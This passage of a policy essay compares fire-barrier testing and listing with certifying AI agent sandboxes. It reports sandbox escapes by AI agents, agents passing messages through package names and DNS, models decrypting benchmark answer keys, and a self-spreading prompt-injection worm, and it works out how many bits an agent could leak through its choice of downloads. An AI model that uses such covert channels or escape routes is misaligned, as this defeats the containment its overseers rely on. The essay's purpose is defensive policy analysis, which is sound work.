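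The leakage figure is based on the agent's choice of packages, since choosing one out of 2,000 conveys log₂(2,000), or about 11, bits. If the agent had agreed on a code with someone who could see its requests, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key by downloading 24 packages in a particular order. With 50 downloads it could leak almost 550 bits, or about 70 characters of text. The owner could stop this by storing all 2,000 packages in the sandbox before the task begins.

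The three results shouldn't be combined into one grade, because this proxy would be a good choice for an owner worried about escape but a poor one for stopping malicious code. With no failures in 3,000 attempts, the rate of unauthorised actions could be up to 0.1% by the rule of three. But the scanner missed 8% of the malicious packages, and with only 50 trials the true miss rate could be as high as 17%.

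To fill in the entry for crashes, a laboratory could use the power-system workshop's methods, such as deliberately overloading the proxy or damaging its settings. It should also check that the closure doesn't make recovery harder. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The product's automatic check let a malicious program start and then, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

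### An attacker that looks for gaps

Landwehr warned in the abstract of a talk that a metaphor causes trouble when it "blinds us to the underlying reality". The most obvious danger in comparing AI to fire is that AI models, unlike fire, get better at finding gaps every year.

Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to forbid. Claude models have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. They have also recognised which benchmark they were taking and used that knowledge to decrypt its answer key.

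A barrier that holds against one model can fail against a more capable one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test from the blog of the security company Trail of Bits. The tester suspected that GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of an ordinary virtual machine, and the model did so often enough to remove all doubt. Even running the machine with a display gave the model more to attack.

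The best reply is to test the closure again whenever a stronger model comes out, though a test with today's models can't show how the closure will perform against next year's. It is also often unclear which of two models is stronger, since one may be better at most tasks but worse at breaking into package services. Retesting also takes time. If a stronger model came out every three months and each test took a month, an owner who always upgraded immediately would have no valid listing for a third of the time. AI companies could shorten the gap by giving testing laboratories early access to new models. They would have to do the same for models they use only internally, like some of those that escaped at OpenAI.

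Retesting is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Whoever issues the rating also has to state which attacker it covers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) does this for twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems while they are in use, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that is running the system itself.

But better models may not be the main cause of the recent escapes. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in much the same way with suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure than they were. If he is right, even a cheap test with an old model would expose many weak sandboxes.

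### Software that changes after a test

A seal in a wall stays as it is until somebody disturbs it, but vendors update software often. The usual answer is version pinning, in which the owner fixes the exact version of a program and everything it depends on. A digital signature also lets the owner check who released the program.

Signatures provide less assurance than they seem to. The medical-device draft lists them among measures that establish where software came from, separately from measures that remove flaws. In spring 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week. According to de la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey (2026), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, the attacker left Axios's own code unchanged and added a malicious package to the list of packages it depends on. A signature would have helped little if the attacker could sign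 releases from the stolen account.

Pinning would have protected a sandbox that kept using an earlier version of Axios. But it also keeps old flaws in place, which was a serious problem in the earlier certification schemes. The bill of materials lets an owner look up whether a newly discovered flaw affects any listed component. For software the owner runs, pinning is good enough as long as the scheme lets the owner install urgent fixes before the next test.

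### Remote tools that change unseen

Pinning doesn't work for a tool on somebody else's computer, because its operator can replace the software without telling anyone. The best technical reply is attestation, in which the remote computer proves what it is running:

1. The laboratory tests the tool and publishes the fingerprint of its code.
2. A security chip in the remote computer records the fingerprint of the code that the computer loads.
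3. The chip signs this record with a secret key that the tool's operator isn't supposed to be able to read.
4. The agent's runtime compares the two fingerprints and refuses to use the tool if they differ.

This should catch an ordinary update. A determined operator may be able to defeat it, and Ansari counts operators who subvert attestation among the threats. Attestation also covers only the program, so a search tool can run the same code as before and still return a page that somebody poisoned last night. If the tool calls another service, that service needs its own attestation.

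An expiry date limits how long a change that attestation misses can go untested, but the wait can still be long. If a tool changes at a random time during a 90-day listing, the next test comes 45 days later on average. Even together, attestation and expiry aren't enough for a remote tool that handles anything sensitive. The owner should assume that the tool can change, limit what the agent sends to it and treat everything it returns as untrusted.

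### Content that does harm by what it means

A firestop seals the gap around a water pipe regardless of what is in the water. With an agent's channels, the danger is often in what comes through, such as malicious packages and prompt injections.

The owner can respond by narrowing what the channel carries. The medical-device draft recommends accepting only the most restricted form of input that still does the job and checking it before the program processes it. In the spreadsheet errand, the forecast channel could carry only dates, temperatures and chances of rain. That would leave no room for a hidden instruction, though the numbers could still be wrong.

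Free text is much harder to secure than simple data, for which narrower functions are enough. Anthropic has Claude Code summarise web search results instead of passing the raw pages to the model, which reduces the risk of prompt injection. But a summary can repeat a false claim, and the model that writes it still has to read the malicious page. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, and a coding agent has to run strangers' code. For these jobs, no closure can remove the danger without making the system much less useful.

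### Green on whether sandboxing is sufficient

Green, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, writes as an outsider to AI safety and is mostly assessing other people's arguments. He starts with OpenAI's package service, then shows that the problem extended beyond it. In September 2026, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. An inventory of openings could easily omit DNS, because people think of it as part of the network rather than as a separate service.

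A later passage, which Willison quotes, considers how a worm could spread among AI agents. A worm gets each victim to pass it on, so it needs a message that can take over an agent and an agent that will send the message to others. Green argues that OpenAI's agents came close to supplying both, since the instructions they left for each other changed what the recipients did. If the package service were email or shared documents, and the test sandboxes were people's personal agents, a worm would have what it needs. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, though Green says nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

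Such a worm could spread without breaking out of any sandbox, because each agent would just receive an ordinary message through a permitted channel and send another one. If each hijacked agent contacts *k* others, and each of those has a probability *q* of being taken over, then each hijacked agent produces *kq* new ones on average. With 10 contacts and a 5% chance, *kq* is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about two in total on average. With a 20% chance, *kq* is 2, so the average number of newly hijacked agents doubles each round and passes 1,000 in the tenth.

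Limiting each agent to four contacts would bring the second figure down to 0.8, and the worm would die out even with the same weak filter. The draft listing does not account for this because it covers only one sandbox, while the risk depends on how many agents are connected and how many would follow the message.

### Fewer openings, a second closure or a better-behaved model

Often the owner can just remove an opening. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) first among its ten principles for managing agent risks. Participants in the power-system workshop agreed that developers should disable functions nobody needs, but warned that an attacker might switch a disabled function back on if it was still in the software.

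Credentials are a good first channel for a trial listing. Willison describes a sandbox from the software company Deno in which code sees only a placeholder for a secret key. When the code sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key. The agent can't steal the key, but it can still do anything the key allows at that address.

Removing an opening has a big advantage over testing it, because nobody has to predict what the next model will be able to do with it. A second closure can help protect the openings that remain, but only against some problems. A separate network filter around the package proxy could block most outside addresses even if an agent took over the proxy. It would still let through a malicious package from the approved site, and if the filter and the proxy ran on the same unpatched kernel, one flaw could defeat both.

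People disagree most about how far to rely on the model's own restraint. Brooker (2026) thinks agents belong in a box, meaning exact controls outside the agent that limit which tools it can call and what it can do with them. He thinks careful training and prompting help agents succeed more often but are "insufficient for safety", because people build agents to be flexible. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that many people in AI safety have instead treated the 2026 incidents mainly as an alignment problem, meaning that the models themselves wanted or did the wrong thing. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

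Brooker is right about package proxies. A simple program can always decide whether a sandbox may upload a file, so there is no reason to depend on the model's good behaviour. But when an agent fills in a web form, whether the form does harm depends on what the user wanted. No exact rule can settle that, so the owner has to rely on the model's judgment, ask the user or give up the function.

### Small channels that could follow a published rule

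Building codes let builders seal some simple openings without a tested system. AI channels need similar exceptions, or the laboratories won't keep up. Landwehr wanted his code to leave out any requirement that only expert human review could satisfy, because qualified reviewers would become a bottleneck.

Four kinds of channel look simple enough for a rule that an owner could follow without a laboratory:

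| Channel | Possible rule | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stored packages | Load approved packages before the task, make them read-only and give each sandbox its own copy | One of the packages may be malicious |
| User's files | Provide read-only copies of files the user chose, with no links to other folders | A file may contain hidden instructions |
| Incoming data | Send the same numbers and dates to every sandbox on a fixed schedule, with no requests going out | The data may be wrong |
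| Task result | Release one answer from a short fixed list, at a fixed time | The answer can carry a few bits |

Limiting a channel to small files doesn't make it safe. benn's *So that's what alignment means*, a commentary on the OpenAI incident, describes how agents lost the ability to save files to the package service after the July repair. They could still create empty items there, so they put their messages in the items' names. An exception should therefore count everything the agent can choose, including names, order and timing.

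The rule also needs a combined limit for all the exempt channels, much as the building code limits the total area of electrical boxes in a wall. If the limit were 64 bits per task, a 256-bit key could still leak over four tasks if they all used the same key and someone collected the results. The limit would therefore have to apply to each secret as well as each task.

An exception should end where a simple channel joins a more complicated one, for the same reason that the fire code restricts joining a steel pipe to a plastic one. Stored packages wouldn't qualify for the exception if they came from a server that other sandboxes could write to. Web search, email, remote MCP servers and any credential that lets an agent change something outside the sandbox wouldn't qualify either. In the spreadsheet errand, the forecast could arrive as a simple data feed under the published rule, but the calendar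 connector would still need a full test.

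## Who would test and list the closures

To test the calendar connector fully, somebody would have to write the test, run it, publish the result and keep the connector switched off if it failed. Builders divide the same kind of work for fire seals among several people, so that one mistake or one financial interest is less likely to put an unsafe seal in a wall.

### Six jobs and who does them

| Job | For a pipe seal | For an AI channel now |
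|---|---|---|
| Standard writer | ASTM or UL defines the furnace test | Researchers publish benchmarks and NIST publishes guidance, but there is no agreed test of a closure |
| Laboratory | Tests a specimen | Usually the AI company's staff, sometimes a security firm, research group or government institute |
| Listing body | Publishes the result and its conditions | AI companies, in their own connector directories |
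| Installer | Firestop contractor | Engineers at the AI company or its customer |
| Inspector | Special inspector or building department | The same company's security team |
| Official who can refuse occupancy | Local building official | Usually nobody outside the company |

Builders don't keep these jobs completely separate. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes three organisations that grew out of one laboratory. One writes standards, and another, UL Solutions, tests and lists products. Firestop manufacturers also write most of the engineering judgments about untested seals. But the building official works for none of these organisations and can refuse to let people occupy the building.

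In an AI sandbox, some of these jobs may not be done at all, and one company often does all the others. OpenAI chose the package service, connected its sandboxes to it, tested the arrangement, repaired it in July 2026 and restarted its evaluations a day later.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have helped in June, when the on-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. But the people who can stop a run still work for OpenAI, which wants the run finished.

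### How fire insurers came to run laboratories

In 1835 Zachariah Allen made his Rhode Island textile mill less likely to burn down and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*. Allen then recruited other mill owners who took fire prevention seriously, and they formed a mutual insurance company, in which the policyholders share one another's losses.

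At first the members knew one another's mills. According to Hagley, a museum and library of business history, the company could keep premiums low only by keeping losses low, which became harder as it expanded. By the late 1870s the associated mutual companies had a division to inspect the factories of members and applicants.

They founded a laboratory in 1886. It began with sprinklers and electrical fittings, and in 1897 it published its recommendations in a nine-page booklet (FM Approvals' *130 Years of Loss Prevention and Standards* (2016)). FM Approvals says the modern version covers more than 60,000 products.

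The insurers had good reason to want accurate results, because their members paid for the laboratory and could lose money if it wrongly approved or rejected a sprinkler. Suppose 100 mills worth $100,000 each insure one another. If 1% of mills without working sprinklers burn down each year, but only 0.2% of mills with them do, sprinklers reduce the expected losses from $100,000 a year to $20,000. If the laboratory approves a sprinkler that doesn't work, the members can expect to lose an extra $80,000 a year. If it rejects a good one, they may have to buy something more expensive.

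Underwriters Laboratories also began with insurers' money. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had examined the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, set up a one-room laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station with support from two insurers' associations. The equipment, some furniture and a few electrical instruments, cost $350, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, an encyclopedia entry.

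Today manufacturers pay UL Solutions to test their products. They also apply to FM Approvals, which lets them use its label only after it completes its tests and a first audit. But FM Approvals belongs to an insurer that has to pay when approved equipment fails in a customer's factory, so it still has some of the incentive that Allen's mutual had.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which private laboratories are competent to certify products for workplaces. OSHA (2001) describes this recognition as an acknowledgement of a laboratory's ability, not a delegation of government authority. This oversight can be slow. Factory Mutual's temporary recognition was due to expire in June 1993, but by March 1995 OSHA had still not made a final decision on renewing it (OSHA, 1995).

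An insurer that covered damage by AI agents would have a similar reason to want good tests. But it would have only a few years of losses to learn from, while the mill owners had seen many fires. It could also face hundreds of claims at once if a proxy that all its customers used had a flaw, whereas mills in different towns rarely burn down at the same time. It might therefore charge high premiums, or exclude the largest losses and so have much less reason to prevent them.

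### Thermo-Lag

Nuclear plants installed a material called Thermo-Lag around electrical cables to protect them from fire. After the Browns Ferry fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for one-hour barriers in areas with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers, and three-hour barriers in areas without them. Thermal Science, Inc. (TSI) began selling Thermo-Lag to nuclear plants in the early 1980s, and it became the plants' most common fire barrier.

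TSI said an independent company, Industrial Testing Laboratories, had tested the material. But NRC's *EA-95-009* (1999), an order imposing a fine, found that TSI had written the test reports itself and issued them on the laboratory's stationery. Someone from the laboratory watched on the day of a test and checked the furnace readings, but had no part in building or approving the specimen. In one case nobody from the laboratory watched the test, and TSI put the laboratory's cover sheet on a note TSI had written.

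The specimens also differed from the barriers in the plants. Most specimens in the tests TSI sent to NRC weren't built according to TSI's own installation manual, so even honestly reported furnace readings would have been little evidence of how a barrier would perform if a plant had followed the manual.

In October 1989 the Southwest Research Institute tested a Thermo-Lag fire barrier meant to last three hours for Gulf States Utilities, an electricity company and Thermo-Lag customer. The barrier failed within about an hour, and the cable tray inside collapsed within an hour and a half (NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991)).

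Two years later NRC staff asked TSI's president, Rubin Feldman, how independent the laboratory's work had been. He said it was "as independent as you can make it". In December 1991 NRC inspectors visited TSI and learned who had written the reports.

NRC then asked NIST to test some panels. NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-55* (1992) reports that a one-hour panel exceeded the temperature limit after about 22 minutes and burned through after 46. At one point a sensor on the side away from the furnace was hotter than the furnace, because the panel was burning. A three-hour panel stayed within the limit for two hours and 20 minutes. The furnace heated only an area about two feet square on each panel, so these times aren't ratings for a full installation.

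An NRC review team concluded that Thermo-Lag's fire ratings were "indeterminate". It also found that some plant owners hadn't properly evaluated the tests they relied on.

A jury acquitted TSI and Feldman of all criminal charges in 1995. Four years later the NRC imposed a civil penalty of $900,000 for nine violations, all of which TSI denied.

NRC's own checks had also failed. Its Office of the Inspector General found that staff had accepted test results that turned out to be false. In 1993 NRC's chairman quoted to Congress a staff report that said poor follow-up had delayed action by at least three to five years.

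The chairman also promised that NRC would examine other fire barriers. One was Hemyc, a ceramic-fibre wrap that NRC had approved for a plant in 1983 based on a Spanish test. In September 1993, NRC staff were present at NIST when a small specimen of Hemyc rated for one hour lasted 23 minutes. The Inspector General found no sign that NRC had warned the plants.

NRC inspectors questioned Hemyc's original tests in 1999, partly because the tests had checked whether the cables still carried current but not how hot they got. The next year, NRC staff judged the Spanish test inconclusive. The nuclear industry replied in 2001 that its plants complied with the rules because NRC had already accepted the tests. Hemyc failed a full-scale test in March 2005, more than 11 years after the small specimen had failed. According to NRC's records, Hemyc was installed in 15 reactors.

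The industry's reply shows how a listing can get in the way of safety. Once an official has accepted a product, its owners can use the old approval to argue against acting on new evidence.

### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the tower's cladding panels and insulation.

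Celotex made most of the insulation. It wanted to sell its foam boards for buildings more than 18 metres tall, but the first large wall it tested, in early 2014, failed. Another wall, with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places, passed in May. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, issued a report that didn't mention the magnesium oxide boards. Celotex then advertised the insulation as successfully tested, and the Inquiry found that BRE was complicit.

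Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, used a 2005 test of one complete wall to sell its boards for tall buildings in general. It later changed the product, and kept selling the new version after walls built with it performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. In its claims, Kingspan ignored both conditions that matter in a listing, the combination tested and the version tested.

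Arconic made the cladding panels, which had a plastic core between two sheets of aluminium. From 2005 it had test results showing that the panels burned dangerously when folded into the box shape later used on the tower. The Inquiry found that Arconic withheld these results from the British Board of Agrément, a certifier whose 2008 certificate made the panels look much safer than they were. Arconic denies misleading any certifier or customer.

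Several organisations could have caught these problems. The Inquiry criticised the Board for being incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. Another certifier, Local Authority Building Control, accepted manufacturers' wording too readily. The UK's accreditation service supervised the certifiers too loosely. The local council's building control department could have refused to approve the tower's refurbishment, but didn't examine it properly.

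The UK government is acting on all 58 of the Inquiry's recommendations, according to its guidance page *National regulation*, though much of the work needs new legislation. Its *Construction Products Reform White Paper*, published in February 2026, proposes requiring every testing and certification body to have a licence and giving each a legal duty to act in the public interest. The government also plans new public laboratories.

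The Inquiry wanted a new regulator to test and certify products itself. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the government decided to leave that work with the existing bodies. Manufacturers will therefore keep paying the organisations that judge their products, but under closer supervision.

### Who paid, who built the specimen and who checked

| | Thermo-Lag | Celotex's 2014 test |
|---|---|---|
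| Who paid for the test? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who decided what to test? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who wrote the report? | The manufacturer, on the laboratory's stationery | The laboratory, leaving out the extra boards |
| Who was supposed to check? | Plant owners and NRC | Certifiers and local building control |
| What exposed the problem? | A customer's test and an inspection of the manufacturer | Investigations after the fire |

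Manufacturers pay for most honest tests too, so payment alone can't explain these failures. In both cases the manufacturer also controlled the specimen, and the people who relied on the report didn't find out what the specimen contained. If an AI company chose the allowlist, software version and model for its own test, an outside laboratory could make the same mistake. It would be safer for the laboratory to copy the settings from a sandbox in use, without warning the company.

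A manufacturer that can hide failed tests can keep retesting a closure until it passes. Suppose a laboratory wrongly passes a bad closure 10% of the time. If the manufacturer has the closure tested five times and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 tests, it is about 88%. Tests of AI closures are especially easy to repeat, and their results vary from one run to the next.

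The UK white paper proposes a partial remedy, which is to make manufacturers in certification schemes disclose that they have carried out tests and tell the certifier anything that might affect a certificate. An AI scheme could go further by requiring vendors to register each test before it starts, so that a missing result would be obvious.

### AI companies and their directories

AI companies know their own sandboxes best, can switch off a channel immediately, and have staff who are good at attacking sandboxes. Anthropic has also published the code of Claude Code's local sandbox so that outsiders can examine it. But these companies have reasons to avoid a delay or an embarrassing result. They also share their engineers' blind spots, and an outside party had to report that files could leave Cowork through an approved domain.

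Connector directories are the closest thing AI has to a list of approved closures, and they deal with individual channels. OpenAI reviews apps for ChatGPT, and Anthropic reviews connectors. Anthropic advises users to treat anything outside its directory as untrusted and to try it with fake data first.

A directory's operator can remove a bad connector, but reviewing a connector on its own can miss poisoned data and dangerous combinations of tools. A directory entry also shows users that the connector passed a review, but includes no measured failure rate.

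### Private certificates

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has revived the insurers' approach. It launched in 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it combines with outside audits and insurance. The standard covers areas such as security, privacy and reliability, and includes requirements for tool calls. The certificate applies to a company's agent as a whole, so a buyer can't use it to check how well a single proxy or connector performs.

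Combining certification with insurance is promising, because an insurer that pays claims will learn which certified agents cause losses. But the vendor still pays for the certificate, and an insurer can also limit its losses by writing exclusions into the policy. A buyer would want to know whether the policy covers damage to outsiders, such as Hugging Face in the OpenAI incident, or only the customer's own losses.

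UL Solutions has also begun certifying AI-based products, under requirements called UL 3115. This certification, too, covers a product as a whole. UL's long experience with factories and furnaces may help with record-keeping and inspections, but it is little evidence that UL can find an unknown flaw in a package service.

### Outside investigators

After its 2026 incident, OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and invited METR to study how the agents had behaved.

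The second investigation had much better access than most outsiders get. OpenAI invited METR's team back twice, partly to provide a fuller set of transcripts, and METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from that reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and didn't check its claims.

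A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The Board has the legal power to demand evidence, whereas METR depended on an invitation.

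These investigators were looking at an incident, not certifying a sandbox, and they couldn't stop OpenAI from restarting its evaluations. A company would get more useful evidence about its package service if it invited the same kind of team to test that opening before an incident and let the team choose the settings.

### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK's AISI don't sell AI products or depend on vendors' fees. They have also shown skill at attacking AI agents. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor reported on new attacks it had developed with AISI against an agent in the AgentDojo benchmark. The best succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

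Later that year CAISI found that an attacker could take control of the computer systems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The finding was about specific weaknesses in a product, but both institutes mostly evaluate models or whole agents, and neither publishes a list of approved closures.

Their access depends largely on agreements with AI companies, and neither can refuse permission for a sandbox to operate. Government testers can also struggle to control the openings in their own sandboxes, as AISI found when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Any listing scheme would need to inspect the laboratories' sandboxes as well as the vendors'.

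| Candidate | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to refuse | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company testing itself | None | Full | High | Over its own systems | Channels or whole systems |
| Connector directory | Low | Limited for remote servers | Varies | Over one company's products | Individual channels |
| Private certifier | Moderate, since vendors pay | By contract | Depends on the auditor | Can withhold a certificate | Whole products |
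| Invited investigator | Moderate | Set by the company | High | None | Incidents and model behaviour |
| CAISI or AISI | High | Mostly by agreement | High | None | Mostly models and whole agents |

None of these could do the whole job now. The best combination would probably be a government institute that sets the test and several private laboratories that run it. The institute should choose the laboratory for each test, because a vendor allowed to choose will tend to prefer a lenient one. The directories could then refuse connectors that failed.

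### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring outside tests of sandbox components. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and lists some types as "important" because a flaw in them could do a lot of damage. The stricter of its two classes of important products includes hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and container runtimes, which run isolated programs on a shared operating system. It also includes firewalls and intrusion-detection systems.

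Manufacturers of these products generally can't approve them alone. An outside body has to examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system, unless the product has a suitable European security certificate. As adopted in 2024, the Act phases in these duties:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for approving the outside assessment bodies |
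| September 11, 2026 | Duty to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties, including assessment before sale |

So in December 2026, a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a hypervisor but can still sell a new hypervisor without this assessment.

The Act will leave large gaps for AI sandboxes. Many sandboxes rely on open-source container software, and developers of open-source products in these classes can assess their own work if they publish the technical documents. A product doesn't fall into the stricter class just because it contains a hypervisor, so a desktop agent that runs inside a virtual machine may not need an outside assessment. Companies don't normally sell the sandboxes they build for their own research, so the Act probably won't cover those.

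Whether an AI proxy counts as a firewall will depend on its main function. A calendar connector almost certainly won't count as one. Even an assessed firewall could have an allowlist that lets files out, because the customer writes the list after buying the product.

Other AI laws mostly regulate models. Ansari compares the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging voluntary code, which all use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which models need extra attention. None of their thresholds creates a duty that depends on how people run a model after training. A company could connect the same model to 40 more services without crossing any threshold.

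NIST has worked more directly on agents, and has been developing sets of security controls for AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents, and in February it announced a wider programme on agent standards. Such guidance could supply the test that a listing scheme needs, but companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

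Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

These proposals differ in how far outsiders could intervene. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but not binding federal safety standards.

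An evaluator inside the company could solve the access problem, and the power to block a model would resemble a building official's power to refuse occupancy. But the evaluator would be testing models, and a model can pass and then escape from a badly connected sandbox. Approval before release could also come too late, since the OpenAI agents escaped while the company was still testing them.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. This liability could matter as much as the evaluators, because developers who had to pay for the damage would want insurance, and their insurers would have a reason to find out which closures work.

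### Should listing be mandatory?

The best argument for a mandatory scheme is that sandbox failures can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer for the sandbox and had no chance to ask for a certificate before the evaluation began. Buyers can put pressure on vendors, but they have less reason to protect strangers.

A voluntary scheme would also attract the most careful companies first. A company that never checks whether its sandbox can reach the internet is unlikely to pay somebody else to check. A mandatory scheme would cover that company and stop its competitors from losing money by being more careful.

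Cost is the main objection. The invented listing for a package proxy was based on $50,000 of computing for each test and a new test every 90 days, or about $200,000 a year before salaries. A large AI company could easily pay this, but a hobbyist who gives away an MCP server couldn't. Building rules raise the same problem. The UK government estimates that about 94% of the country's 28,300 manufacturers of construction products have fewer than 50 employees.

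There also aren't enough testers. If all 950 servers in Anthropic's directory needed that test four times a year, laboratories would run 3,800 tests annually. At $50,000 each, the computing would cost $190 million. If each test took six people two weeks, the work would require about 1,000 full-time testers. Most connectors are simpler than a package proxy, so the real figures could be much lower, but the directory contains only a small fraction of the servers on the public registry.

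AI could do some of this testing. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during its investigation, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as "often-unreliable". People should therefore check the important results. A laboratory that depended on one company's models to test that company's sandboxes would also be less independent than it looked, so it should use models from several companies.

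A mandatory scheme could also make safety worse if owners stopped looking for problems once they had a certificate, as the Hemyc case suggests. The scheme would need a rule that strong new evidence against a closure suspends its listing immediately, even if the original test was sound. Someone would need the authority to enforce the suspension while the vendor disputed it.

The scheme could reduce the burden on small developers by charging the platforms that profit from their connectors. One test of a popular proxy could serve thousands of users if they all kept the tested settings. But each company would still have to check its own connections.
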